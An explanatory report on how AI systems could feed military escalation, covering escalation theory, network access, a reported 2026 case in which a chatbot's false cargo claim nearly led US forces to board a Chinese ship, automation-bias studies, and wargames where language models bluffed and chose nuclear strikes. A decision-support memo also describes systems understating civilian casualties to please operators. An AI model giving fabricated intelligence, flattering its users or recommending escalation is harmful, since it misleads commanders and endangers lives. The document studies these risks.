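# How AI systems could contribute to military escalation, and how much depends on network access

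## How crises escalate, and what access an AI system can have

Military escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations and steer drones. Researchers have described several ways such systems could help turn a crisis into a war. They might give commanders a false picture of an enemy, recommend a reckless course, break into a rival's computers, fire weapons faster than people can supervise, or make a nuclear-armed state fear for its arsenal. One state's lead in AI might also give another a reason to strike first. In some scenarios, an AI system itself tries to start a war.

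Many of these scenarios assume that someone has connected the AI system to networks on which it can act, and critics reply that no sensible developer would do this. Assessing that objection requires some concepts from the study of international crises and from computing. AI is a broad term. *Code Command and Conflict* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, applies it to digital or physical systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence, with varying degrees of autonomy. It gives an estimate of $9.2 billion for global military spending on AI in 2023, double the 2022 figure.

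### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

An act escalates a conflict when it crosses a threshold, which is a limit that at least one side treats as important, such as a border, a class of target or a type of weapon. Thresholds are a matter of perception, so two governments can disagree about whether an attack crossed one. In 1995 NATO used cruise missiles for the first time in the Bosnian war, against a Bosnian Serb air-defence site. Its planners had chosen the missile for practical reasons, but Serb leaders saw its use as a major escalation.

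Scholars sort escalation by what the actor intended. Escalation is deliberate when a party intends it, inadvertent when the other side sees an intended act as more threatening than the actor meant it to be, and accidental when it results from an act that nobody with authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised attack. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), 2025) uses the same division.

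Escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. Suppose two states dispute a strait, and one state's destroyer fires a missile that wrecks a radar station on the other's coast. The escalation is deliberate if the attacking government ordered the strike knowing that the defender would see it as widening the fight. It is inadvertent if the government ordered the strike believing that the radar only tracked ships and expecting an angry protest, but the defender also relied on the radar for warning of nuclear attack and its leaders now think such an attack is about to begin. It is accidental if nobody ordered the strike and a software fault launched the missile during a drill.

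The defender sees the same ruined radar in every version and has to guess what caused the damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, makes the general point that others can mistake errors for deliberate acts in military settings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the policy researcher Chris Meserole, who expects that a state would find it exceedingly difficult to calm a crisis once a rival had mistaken its AI accident for aggression.

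The categories matter because they call for different remedies. A threat of retaliation may deter a government from a step it is considering, but it cannot deter the government from crossing a threshold it has not noticed. The remedy in that case is to tell the government where the threshold is, though the message may not get through. In 1950 China tried to signal that it would enter the Korean War if United Nations forces kept moving north, but Washington did not understand the message. Accidents call for reliable equipment and clear orders.

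A single crisis can also mix the categories. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) gives the example of a third party that hacks a state's nuclear command and control while posing as someone else, leading the victim to conclude that a rival is preparing to strike. Nuclear command and control comprises the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. If the victim then attacks, it does so deliberately, but because of a mistake about who did what.

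### The escalation ladder

The best-known description of how conflicts grow is the escalation ladder, which the American strategist Herman Kahn set out in *On Escalation* (1965). It has 44 rungs, from manoeuvring short of a crisis up to what he called "spasm or insensate war". Some gaps between rungs act as firebreaks, which both sides can recognise and hesitate to cross. The clearest firebreak is between conventional and nuclear war.

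In a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute, a think tank he co-founded, Kahn called the ladder "a methodological device" for listing a strategist's options, and he denied that any path from a small crisis to all-out war was inevitable. He also held that states usually refrain from escalating more because they fear the other side will react, or overreact, than because of the drawbacks of the step itself. If he was right, restraint depends heavily on how each side expects the other to behave, and governments may come to consult software about this.

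The ladder metaphor has limits. Johnson notes that states can skip rungs, climb down, or be on different rungs at the same time. He predicts that AI will create new rungs and shortcuts between the old ones. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) likewise predicts that AI-enabled "grey zone" activity (hostile acts short of open war) could carry a minor crisis past the intermediate rungs to a major war. The metaphor also implies that each step is deliberate, but a state can escalate without deciding to.

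### Posen's causes of inadvertent escalation

In *Inadvertent Escalation*, the political scientist Barry Posen (1992) argued that ordinary conventional operations can create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even without an accident and even if nobody wants nuclear war. He considered a war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet bloc. NATO aircraft would attack Soviet air-defence radars to protect themselves, and NATO navies would hunt Soviet submarines, including those that carried nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders could see this as an attempt to blind their country and destroy its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons able to survive a first attack and retaliate. They would then have a reason to use those weapons before losing them.

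Posen identified three causes of such outcomes: the security dilemma, the fog of war and offensive doctrine.

The security dilemma is the problem that steps a state takes to protect itself often make its rivals less secure. A rival usually cannot tell whether a new missile or a mobilisation is for defence or attack, so it assumes the worst and raises its own readiness. Because the first state knows its intentions were defensive, it sees this response as unprovoked hostility.

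The fog of war is the confusion that comes from gathering and passing on information during a conflict. Johnson writes that it makes leaders less able to control their own forces, less able to tell an opponent's defensive moves from offensive ones, and more worried about a surprise attack. A government may cross a threshold because it does not know exactly what its own ships are doing.

Offensive doctrine is a military preference for striking early and deep, at the enemy's command posts, radars and missiles. Attacking these targets makes tactical sense, but the enemy may also depend on them for nuclear retaliation. Johnson applies this point to the United States and China. American planners favour attacks on an opponent's command systems, and China mixes its nuclear and conventional missile forces, so China could mistake a strike meant to win a conventional battle for an attempt to destroy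 its nuclear forces.

*Pathways to Disaster* (2023), a brief on Russia's war against Ukraine, treats entanglement as a cause of escalation in its own right. Entanglement is the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional forces, so that an attack on one threatens the other. SIPRI's examples are American early-warning satellites, which watch for both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead.

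Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in *Wars are not accidents* that few wars have broken out without leaders' authorisation, and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. The United States did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Iran's large drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war at the time, though the two countries went to war in June 2025 after Israel chose to attack. Such restraint is a serious objection to any account in which one error leads straight to catastrophe. But leaders need time to think and a reasonably accurate picture of events to hold back, and AI might do harm by weakening these conditions. SIPRI warns that military AI may leave leaders less time to decide and that opaque recommendations may bias them towards acting.

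### What different AI systems do without a person

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to what a user types. By itself it can only produce text, so a wrong or dangerous answer has no effect until a person or other software acts on it.

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Most current agents run a language model in a loop. The model writes a command, other software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. A person may set the task and then leave the agent to work unsupervised. How much the agent can do depends on its tools, which might include a calculator, an email account or a control panel.

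A decision-support system analyses information or proposes options for a person who decides. SIPRI distinguishes systems that describe a situation, systems that predict what may happen next and systems that recommend a course of action, and notes that one product may do more than one of these. The person formally keeps the decision, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken their control over it. SIPRI adds that even a system that only describes a situation can lead its user towards an escalatory conclusion through the way it presents the facts.

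Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. It does not need a language model or any general ability to reason, and some air-defence guns have worked this way for decades. The categories overlap, since a decision-support system may contain a language model and an agent with the right tools could direct autonomous weapons.

### Two scales of network access

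Network access is an AI system's connection to other computers. Describing it takes two scales, because "connected" can mean very different things.

One scale is the network a system can reach. It may have no network access, be on a closed network, or be on the open internet. Owners of closed networks, such as the classified networks of armed forces, keep them separate from the public internet. The other scale is what the system is permitted to do. Read access lets it look at data without changing anything. Write access lets it send messages, run commands or change other systems. Four imagined systems show how the scales combine.

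| Imagined system | Network | Permission | What it can do before a person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on an isolated computer | None | None | Put text on one screen |
| Analyst's assistant on a classified network | Closed | Read | Search secret reports and draft a summary |
| Coding agent on the internet | Open internet | Read and write | Run programs, send messages, change machines that let it in |
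| Agent that issues commands to weapons | Closed | Read and write | Move a drone or order a launch |

The coding agent can reach the most computers, but the weapons agent, which has never been connected to the internet, has the shortest path to killing someone. Someone assured that a military system is "not online" therefore knows little about its risk until they also know what else is on its closed network and whether the system can write to it.

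Read access also carries risks. To fetch a web page, a program has to send a request, and the request can carry information out. Incoming data can do damage too. SIPRI notes that an adversary who tampers with a machine-learning system may cause it to make critical errors in assessing threats. And if the software has a flaw that the system can exploit, the system may be able to do more than its owner meant to allow.

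Even an isolated chatbot can affect the outside world through its user. A human relay is a person who carries an AI system's output to a place the system cannot reach, or who acts on that output. The relay may be a spy or someone who has been deceived, but is more often an employee using the software for the work it was bought to do.

### The chain that every scenario shares

However different the scenarios look, each has the same four links:

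1. An AI system produces an output or takes an action.
2. A route carries the result into the world.
3. Someone reads it, in the sense of forming a view about what it means.
4. Someone responds.

During a standoff, an officer might ask an isolated chatbot about a rival's troop movements and get a confident but wrong answer that the rival will attack by morning. The officer copies the answer into a briefing, and a minister believes it and puts the armed forces on alert. The rival's satellites detect the alert, and its leaders now have to interpret an alarming move by the other side. From there, the crisis can grow without any further AI involvement.

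The weapons agent is connected directly to a missile battery, so the first people to interpret the result of a faulty command may be the ones under fire. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that escalation can arise from the interaction of automated systems, human choices, incomplete information and pressure to respond, without any AI system deciding to start a conflict.

The last two links in the chain don't require people either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional scenario in which governments program their red lines directly into fleets of border drones. One violation sets off an automatic response, which crosses the other side's next line and sets off another. Nothing in the chain rules this out, because software can classify an intrusion and respond to it if its owners give it sensors, weapons and a rule.

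Network access could thus matter at any of the links. An AI system might use it to get information or to act on the world, and another machine might use it to respond. At some links, a person might do the same work instead. So for each way AI could feed a crisis, the question is which links require network access.

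## False analysis that reaches commanders

An AI system can contribute to military action without controlling any armed forces. A model produces a claim from data, an analyst puts the claim into an official format, the document circulates, and commanders act on it. People carry out most of these steps. At each step, some of the doubt about the original evidence can be left out, so commanders may eventually mistake a guess for a finding.

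### How doubt disappears

Suppose a navy wants to know what a freighter is carrying. Its evidence is a cargo list that includes "industrial valves", a poor recording of a phone call, and public shipping records. The linguist who transcribed the call marked one word as uncertain. If an analyst pastes the transcript into a chatbot without that mark, the model cannot account for the uncertainty.

The model may then add an error of its own. Language models sometimes produce statements that have no basis in the data, which engineers call hallucinations, and these can sound as confident as correct answers. The wording of a question can also lead to error. An analyst who asks whether the valves could serve a uranium enrichment plant may well get a yes, since many industrial parts could, and that answer can easily turn into a claim that the valves are components of such a plant.

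A report's formatting can hide where its claims came from. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analytic writing, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumption. Readers who see the usual headings reasonably think someone has done this work, but a language model can fill in the same headings when nobody has done it.

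Once the document circulates, its readers see the conclusion but not the exchange that produced it. A second office may repeat the claim in its own summary, and a third may then count the two reports as separate confirmations. By the time commanders order a boarding, the ship is moving and their staffs are focused on practical questions, such as which helicopter can reach it, more than on the cargo.

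### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces in the Middle East prepared to intercept a Chinese ship there after receiving an intelligence report alleging that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false and had come from a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

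In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) relays CNN's account that an analyst at US Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest (its cargo list). The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) and gave a wrong answer about what was on board. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up that answer in the usual format for intelligence reports. This made the error harder to see because the result looked like any other report, whereas an officer who received a chatbot transcript might have questioned it.

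CNN relied on anonymous sources, who did not all confirm the same claims. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's report at length and keeps the attributions.

| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
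| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The interception plan is therefore the best-supported part of the story, and the most alarming phrase rests on one person's judgement.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is unclear what sort of mistake the chatbot made. Some pumps and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses, and an experienced human analyst might misjudge them too. Mistaking furniture for weapons components would be a much stranger failure. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound.

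CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. If it was an ordinary commercial service, the analyst may have leaked secrets as well as spreading an error. If it was a government system, the error came from a tool that the authorities had chosen to provide.

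Officials found the mistake just before the planned operation, when they looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered the chatbot's role. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they halted the operation before any action on the water, and that the ship continued its voyage. The published accounts do not explain why officials looked more closely. Commanders may always re-examine the evidence before boarding a foreign ship, in which case a safeguard worked, though late. Another possible explanation is that one officer happened to be suspicious, in which case the next false report might get through. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss.

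The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then wrote to the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They asked for immediate investigations by the inspectors general, who audit government departments from within, and for greater public disclosure of the findings. They also asked investigators to look for other significant, undisclosed failures in AI-enabled targeting. Because the letter relied on press reports, it does not independently confirm the episode.

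The chatbot needed very little network access. It had to receive data about the ship, but it did not have to send an order or change another computer, because the analyst passed its claim on. An isolated model could have produced the same claim if the analyst had copied the intelligence into it by hand.

### From a boarding to a war

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, and complains that the technology industry prefers to discuss imaginary dangers. He is right that the danger arose under direct human supervision and did not require a rogue AI. But several more things would have had to go wrong before the United States and China went to war.

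The boarding would have had to go ahead and probably go badly, with deaths among the crew or the boarding party, since a peaceful search would have shown that the report was wrong. Chinese leaders would then have had to treat the boarding as a hostile policy, reject any American explanation and choose a military response over a diplomatic one. Finally, the United States would have had to respond with more force, though someone in authority could have stopped the escalation at any of these points.

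Two American intelligence errors give some support to Lin-Greenberg's argument that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft shadowed it for weeks, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. China protested bitterly and the United States refused to apologise, but neither side used force. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said that its analysts had picked the wrong building, partly because of outdated maps, but many people in China did not believe it. Crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing and China suspended military contacts, but the two countries did not go to war.

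They offer only limited reassurance about 2026. China's armed forces are far stronger than they were in the 1990s, and in the spring of 2026 the United States was already fighting a war in the region. American leaders who believed the cargo was nuclear might also have persisted despite Chinese warnings that would otherwise have stopped them. Beijing might have seen the explanation that a chatbot had made a mistake as an excuse.

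The episode almost caused an armed boarding of a Chinese ship on false grounds. Such a boarding would have raised the risk of war, but "almost started a war" overstates how close the episode came. A small risk can still matter, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one mistaken boarding in ten causes deaths, that one deadly boarding in five leads to a military response, and that one such response in five grows into a war. A single mistaken boarding would then carry a 1 in 250 chance of war. Ten of them, if the risks were independent, would carry a chance of about 4 per cent. The overall risk depends heavily on how often the early steps occur, and AI could make the most difference to those steps.

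### Why people accept the answer

The analyst's failure to catch the error fits a pattern that psychologists had studied for decades before chatbots existed. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put students through a simulated flight task. Some had only a set of gauges, which showed the correct information throughout, and others had the same gauges plus an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while those with only the gauges missed about 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

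That experiment tested students in a simulated cockpit, so its results may not apply to officers assessing intelligence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later studied a task closer to a security decision in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

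If soldiers behave in the same way, a short introduction to AI could make some of them less careful. This matters in practice because the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give its three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading AI models, according to a memo quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. But the participants in the experiment were members of the public, and they were judging aircraft, not long written arguments.

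The nearest comparison for written analysis by professionals comes from business. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment in which management consultants had to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes to solve a problem. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would tend to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of consultants working without AI answered correctly, and those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. The cargo query was similar because its answer depended on combining several incomplete sources. Newer models would solve many problems that GPT-4 could not, but some consultants in the experiment accepted a plausible wrong answer even though they had the evidence they needed to find the right one.

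It is much harder to say how often current models make this kind of error on secret intelligence. A model's score on a public examination does not show how well it would interpret a partial intercept and a vague manifest. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports a large test of a related task, answering questions about current events from public sources. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent, serious sourcing problems in 31 per cent and major inaccuracies in 20 per cent.

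Those percentages come from journalists' tests of consumer products from 2025 and count missing or misleading citations as well as false statements, so they are not an error rate for military AI in 2026. The Maritime Executive points out that recent frontier models are less likely to invent results, although they can still err. But people have less reason to check a tool's next answer after seeing it give a hundred good ones.

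### Human analysts also get things wrong

People produce a lot of false intelligence without AI. No chatbot was involved in the accusation against the *Yinhe*, or in the American claims about Iraqi biological weapons before the 2003 invasion. Those claims relied heavily on a single Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story, and they helped make the public case for the war.

In a disputed example from the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile struck a school in Minab in late February, killing more than 150 people. The senators' letter refers to reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blame people rather than AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands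 of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report on the official investigation, which found that the two central failures were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not share information with one another.

These accounts may be compatible, since software can rely on old data because people failed to update it. The investigators found that a human analyst had recorded the crucial fact, but it did not reach those who needed it. Better connections between computers might have saved lives in Minab. An AI system without access to current data may repeat an old mistake, so cutting systems off from networks is not always the cautious choice for this pathway.

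So the useful comparison is between analysis with AI and analysis without it, and the differences lie in volume, fluency and traceability.

Volume matters most when analysts are looking for something rare. If one of 10,000 ships is carrying nuclear components, a system that wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ships will raise about 100 false alarms. Even if it also flags the guilty ship, any single alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being right. A human team with the same error rate but time to examine only 50 ships would have about a 40 per cent chance of raising any false alarm at all. The system raises more false alarms because it examines far more ships, and somebody has to check every alarm. If the staff who could do this have moved to other work because AI made them seem unnecessary, more false alarms will reach commanders.

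An analyst who does not understand a manifest may write a hesitant or muddled paragraph about it, and a supervisor may notice. If a chatbot writes the paragraph fluently, the supervisor can no longer tell much from the prose about how well anyone understood the evidence. The chatbot also saves the analyst effort that served as a check, because writing a report without one forces the analyst to go back over the sources and explain how they support the conclusion.

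Either human or AI analysis could be easier to trace. A supervisor can ask a human analyst why she believed something, though her memory may be poor and her explanation self-serving. A computer can keep an exact record of the question, the documents retrieved and the answer, which would make some errors easier to investigate than human ones. This helps only if the record accompanies the report. In the ship case, officials did not learn that a chatbot had identified the cargo until they examined the document closely.

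News coverage of the incident shows why access to the original source matters. CNN reported that officials discovered the AI error in a report that a special operations analyst had compiled, but The Jerusalem Post's retelling said the analyst discovered it. Feng attributes the phrase "almost started a war" to CNN's "sources", although only one source used it. Any chain of summaries picks up small errors like these. Readers can correct them in minutes because CNN's wording is public, but a commander with a finished intelligence report may have no similar way to check the original evidence.

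AI also gives outsiders a new way to plant false information. Intelligence services have always fed each other false documents, but those documents had to get past people who knew the subject. A chatbot that draws on public sources may pick up a forged shipping record that nobody on the analyst's side has read. Nothing in the reporting suggests this happened with the Chinese ship, but a third party could plausibly use this method to set two rivals against each other.

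### Rules for systems that only advise

American policy focuses more on weapons that select their own targets than on software that recommends targets to people. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that this leaves a dangerous gap. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, generate target recommendations or rank courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the lack of scrutiny to a presumption that such systems preserve human judgement because a person still authorises the use of force.

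Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider that presumption flawed and illustrate why with an imagined targeting cell. The cell's AI system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one, and the system proposes ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options using only forces already nearby, and the system suggests a bomb with a larger blast radius. Officers still weigh the choice and could refuse, but the software determines which targets they see first and which options they compare, and they have little time to look for others.

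The memo lists several ways such a system could mislead its users. An adversary might corrupt its training data or feed it false sensor readings. The system might give operators the answers they want, for instance by understating civilian casualties. Operators might trust it too much, accept whatever matches their expectations, or gradually lose the ability to do the analysis themselves. Researchers have observed the technical failures in experiments with frontier models. The memo claims these failures could plausibly affect military systems, but it does not estimate how often they do.

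The memo's main remedy is to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. A named individual would be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. People would review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the system would keep readable records of its reasoning. The memo also calls for more testing, stricter purchasing standards and better training.

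The case of the Chinese ship shows a limit of this proposal. A rule for target generation and lethal recommendations might not have covered the analyst's query, because it was about cargo and the planned operation was a boarding, not a strike. Yet the result nearly led armed Americans to board a Chinese vessel. The proposals on records and training fit the case better, provided they apply to ordinary intelligence work. A simple requirement to label AI-generated claims and attach the evidence behind them would have given commanders a reason to check before any aircraft took off.

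The senators go further and write that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard has achieved that for human errors, and an agency that took the demand literally would have to stop using AI for analysis, which would have its own drawbacks. In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), Emelia Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain what commanders hope to gain from AI. Modern forces collect more information than their staffs can read, and software that sorts it could give a commander a better picture of a fast-moving situation and more time to think. In a crisis, this could prevent escalation, for example by helping a navy recognise that an approaching ship is harmless.

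CSET attaches three conditions to this case. Commanders need to define the tasks and circumstances each system is suitable for. They need to know whether its data match the situation they face, which is difficult in war because an enemy tries to do things that nobody has seen before. Operators need enough training to recognise when they should distrust the output. The special operations analyst may have had a capable model and still failed on all three counts, by using a general chatbot for a specialised judgement, relying on fragmentary evidence and missing the error. Schuler notes that AI adoption across the military and intelligence agencies remains decentralised, with different organisations using different systems and safety procedures. Whether an analyst's work meets CSET's conditions therefore depends largely on the unit.

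## Whether language models advise escalation: the wargame experiments

A government with an accurate picture of a crisis can still get bad advice about it. An aide might describe a standoff to a language model, ask what the government should do, and take the answer into a meeting. Because the aide passes on the advice, the model needs no network access, and the danger depends on what it recommends. Researchers have tried to measure what models recommend by giving them imaginary crises and recording their choices. In some experiments nearly every game reached nuclear strikes, while in others the models hardly escalated at all, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers designed the tests.

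### How the experiments work

In a wargame, players make decisions as leaders or commanders in an invented conflict. When the player is a language model, a program acts as the umpire. It sends the model a written scenario, a role and usually a menu of permitted actions. The model chooses, and the program works out the consequences and describes them at the start of the next turn. Researchers score each action by severity to track how far a game has escalated, and they run the same game several times because a model can give different answers to identical questions.

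*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) set the pattern for these experiments. In each game, copies of a single model played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions scored for escalation from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack. The study tested five models, all now long out of date: Meta's Llama 2 Chat, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), every model escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and escalation jumped unpredictably.

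GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one of the five models not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly.

The worry that computers encourage escalation predates language models. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) cites a 2021 study which found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

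### A tournament of nuclear crises

The best-known recent experiment is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more warheads and better technology, and State Beta had a much larger army.

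In each turn, the model first wrote an assessment of the crisis, including how far it could trust its opponent. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a signal, a public statement of what it intended to do, and an action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and then saw what the other had signalled and done. A player could therefore bluff or build a reputation for keeping its word.

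The models chose actions from a 30-rung escalation ladder adapted from Herman Kahn's. Eight rungs were concessions, one was a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten were nuclear. The models saw a verbal description of each rung but not its numerical value, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

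Payne distinguished four levels of nuclear action that news reports have often confused. Nuclear signalling covers alerts, deployments and demonstrations. Tactical use means firing nuclear weapons at military targets. A strategic threat is a threat to destroy cities, and strategic nuclear war means carrying out that attack. In the table below, the model columns give shares of the 14 sides that each model played, counting both sides of its game against itself.

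| Level reached | Games in which at least one side reached it | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical use | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | Three cases | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Both sides used nuclear signalling in 95 per cent of games, the same figure as for tactical nuclear use, so the two are easy to confuse. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), opens with the claim that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios and gives the separate figures only further down.

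The correct figure for tactical use is a share of games, so a game counts even if it has only one strike in 40 turns. The figure may also include some games without a strike, because the ladder places a threat against cities (850) above a limited nuclear strike (450). A model that jumped directly to the threat would pass the tactical threshold without firing anything.

### How the three models played

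Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it usually did more than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them.

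Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. It was also the only model in the tournament that deliberately chose strategic nuclear war. It did so once, on the fourth turn of a game whose scenario included a warning that the enemy was about to strike first.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. It usually did what it said and seldom escalated, and its opponents' written assessments treated this restraint as exploitable. It won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak move rose from 175 in open-ended games, the level of deploying tactical nuclear weapons, to 900 in games with a deadline, a level between a threat against cities and a final warning. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

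In one of these games, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, with one turn left. It described them as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini, its opponent, had just forecast an all-out conventional attack.

This finding has the clearest practical use, because a test without a deadline would have made GPT-5.2 look safe. It is less clear that the deadline itself caused the change. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate time pressure from the rest of the story, which differed a lot between scenarios. He told the model in one deadline scenario that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, and in another that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". A model that then uses nuclear weapons may be responding to the deadline or to a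 briefing that all but recommends them. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would help to separate the two.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. Nuclear moves rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes signalling, and after 18 per cent of those at the tactical level or above. A separate table in the paper puts the latter figure at 14 per cent, or four cases out of 28. Payne's popular account, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), gives 25 per cent as the figure for tactical use, which the paper does not support. On any of these figures, a leader who followed such advice to frighten a rival into retreat would usually have failed, at least against another language model.

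### Rules that reward escalation

The scoring makes the models' refusal to concede less surprising. Each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a lead of five points won the game. A side that conceded therefore lost territory and got nothing in return. In a real crisis, a concession might bring a ceasefire, time to think or an ally's support. Civilian deaths also had no effect on who won the game.

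Another rule discounted threats against cities until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Before then, a threat worth 850 counted as only 350 in the territorial calculation. Payne wanted to reflect the idea that words alone should not win a war, but the rule also made threats more valuable after a first nuclear strike. The models could not see these numbers, but they could see how territory shifted after each turn.

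The simulation also included accidents. Any nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming out one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen, and only the side responsible knew that it was a mistake. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate a game. The post counts 46 of them in 21 games. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars resulted from accidents to GPT-5.2's actions. The model had chosen tactical strikes in one and a final warning in the other, and each accident ended the game before either side could explain or react. The post adds that even the most aggressive model reached the tactical level or higher in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

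Payne clearly reports what caused both accidents, but he also writes that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach the top rung, which is hard to reconcile with the accidents. A realistic simulated crisis should include accidents, but they should not count as evidence of what a model would advise.

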